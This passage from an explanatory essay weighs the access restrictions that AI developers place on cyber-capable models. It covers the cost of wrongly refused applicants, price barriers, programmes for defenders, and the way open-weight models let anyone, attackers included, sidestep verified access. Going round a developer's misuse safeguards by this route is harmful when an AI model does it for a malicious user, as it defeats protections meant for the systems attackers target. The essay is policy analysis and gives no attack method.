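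Stricter checks would turn away more honest people. In an invented example, 100,000 people apply, 100 of them are malicious, and the check rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones. It stops 90 attackers, lets 10 through and wrongly refuses 4,995 honest people, about 55 for each attacker stopped. Such mistakes probably fall mostly on beginners, who have no employer or published work to support their applications. Anthropic said in July that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. It now lets people reapply after seven days.

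Cost excludes others, because an individual needs a paid plan and, at OpenAI, a security key. These expenses are small for a professional in a rich country but may be large for a student in a poor one. Red Team Access requires certified staff or a record of testing, and a small college may have neither.

The developers' replies mostly concern poorer defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a pilot that gives state, local and tribal security staff in the US both access and guided training. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. Both are useful, but they serve people who already protect real systems. A similar scheme for colleges, with accounts restricted to practice machines, would answer the objection much better.

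### Models that need no permission

Access rules cover only people who use the developer's own service. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without applying for access, and someone with bad intentions has good reason to prefer that.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, assumes that open models are less than a year behind the best commercial ones, and concludes that a ban can only delay the problem briefly. He adds that better software around a model can make up for a weaker model. A company in Prague, for example, used a smaller and cheaper model to reproduce the few Anthropic security results that outsiders could verify. AISI estimates an even shorter lag for open models than Schneier does.

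Anthropic largely agrees about the timing. In June it expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It says the restriction was meant to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. This is a good defence of a temporary restriction, provided that the fixes reach users and that users, such as hospitals, install them. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching the flaws that models find.

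Restrictions can also send legitimate users to the same open models. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that banning a technology outright means losing control of it, because people find other ways to get it. He feared that Chinese companies would capture the market. Restrictions forced Hugging Face's staff to switch to a Chinese model during the July break-in.

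The lecturer with the malware class could do the same by running an open-weight model on the university's own machines. This would need no approval from Anthropic or OpenAI, every student could use the model regardless of nationality, and no company could withdraw it in the middle of term. The university would have to buy or rent the hardware and monitor the students' use itself, because no AI company would be watching for misuse. A college that can't afford the hardware would still depend on verified access and may also have the most trouble qualifying for it.
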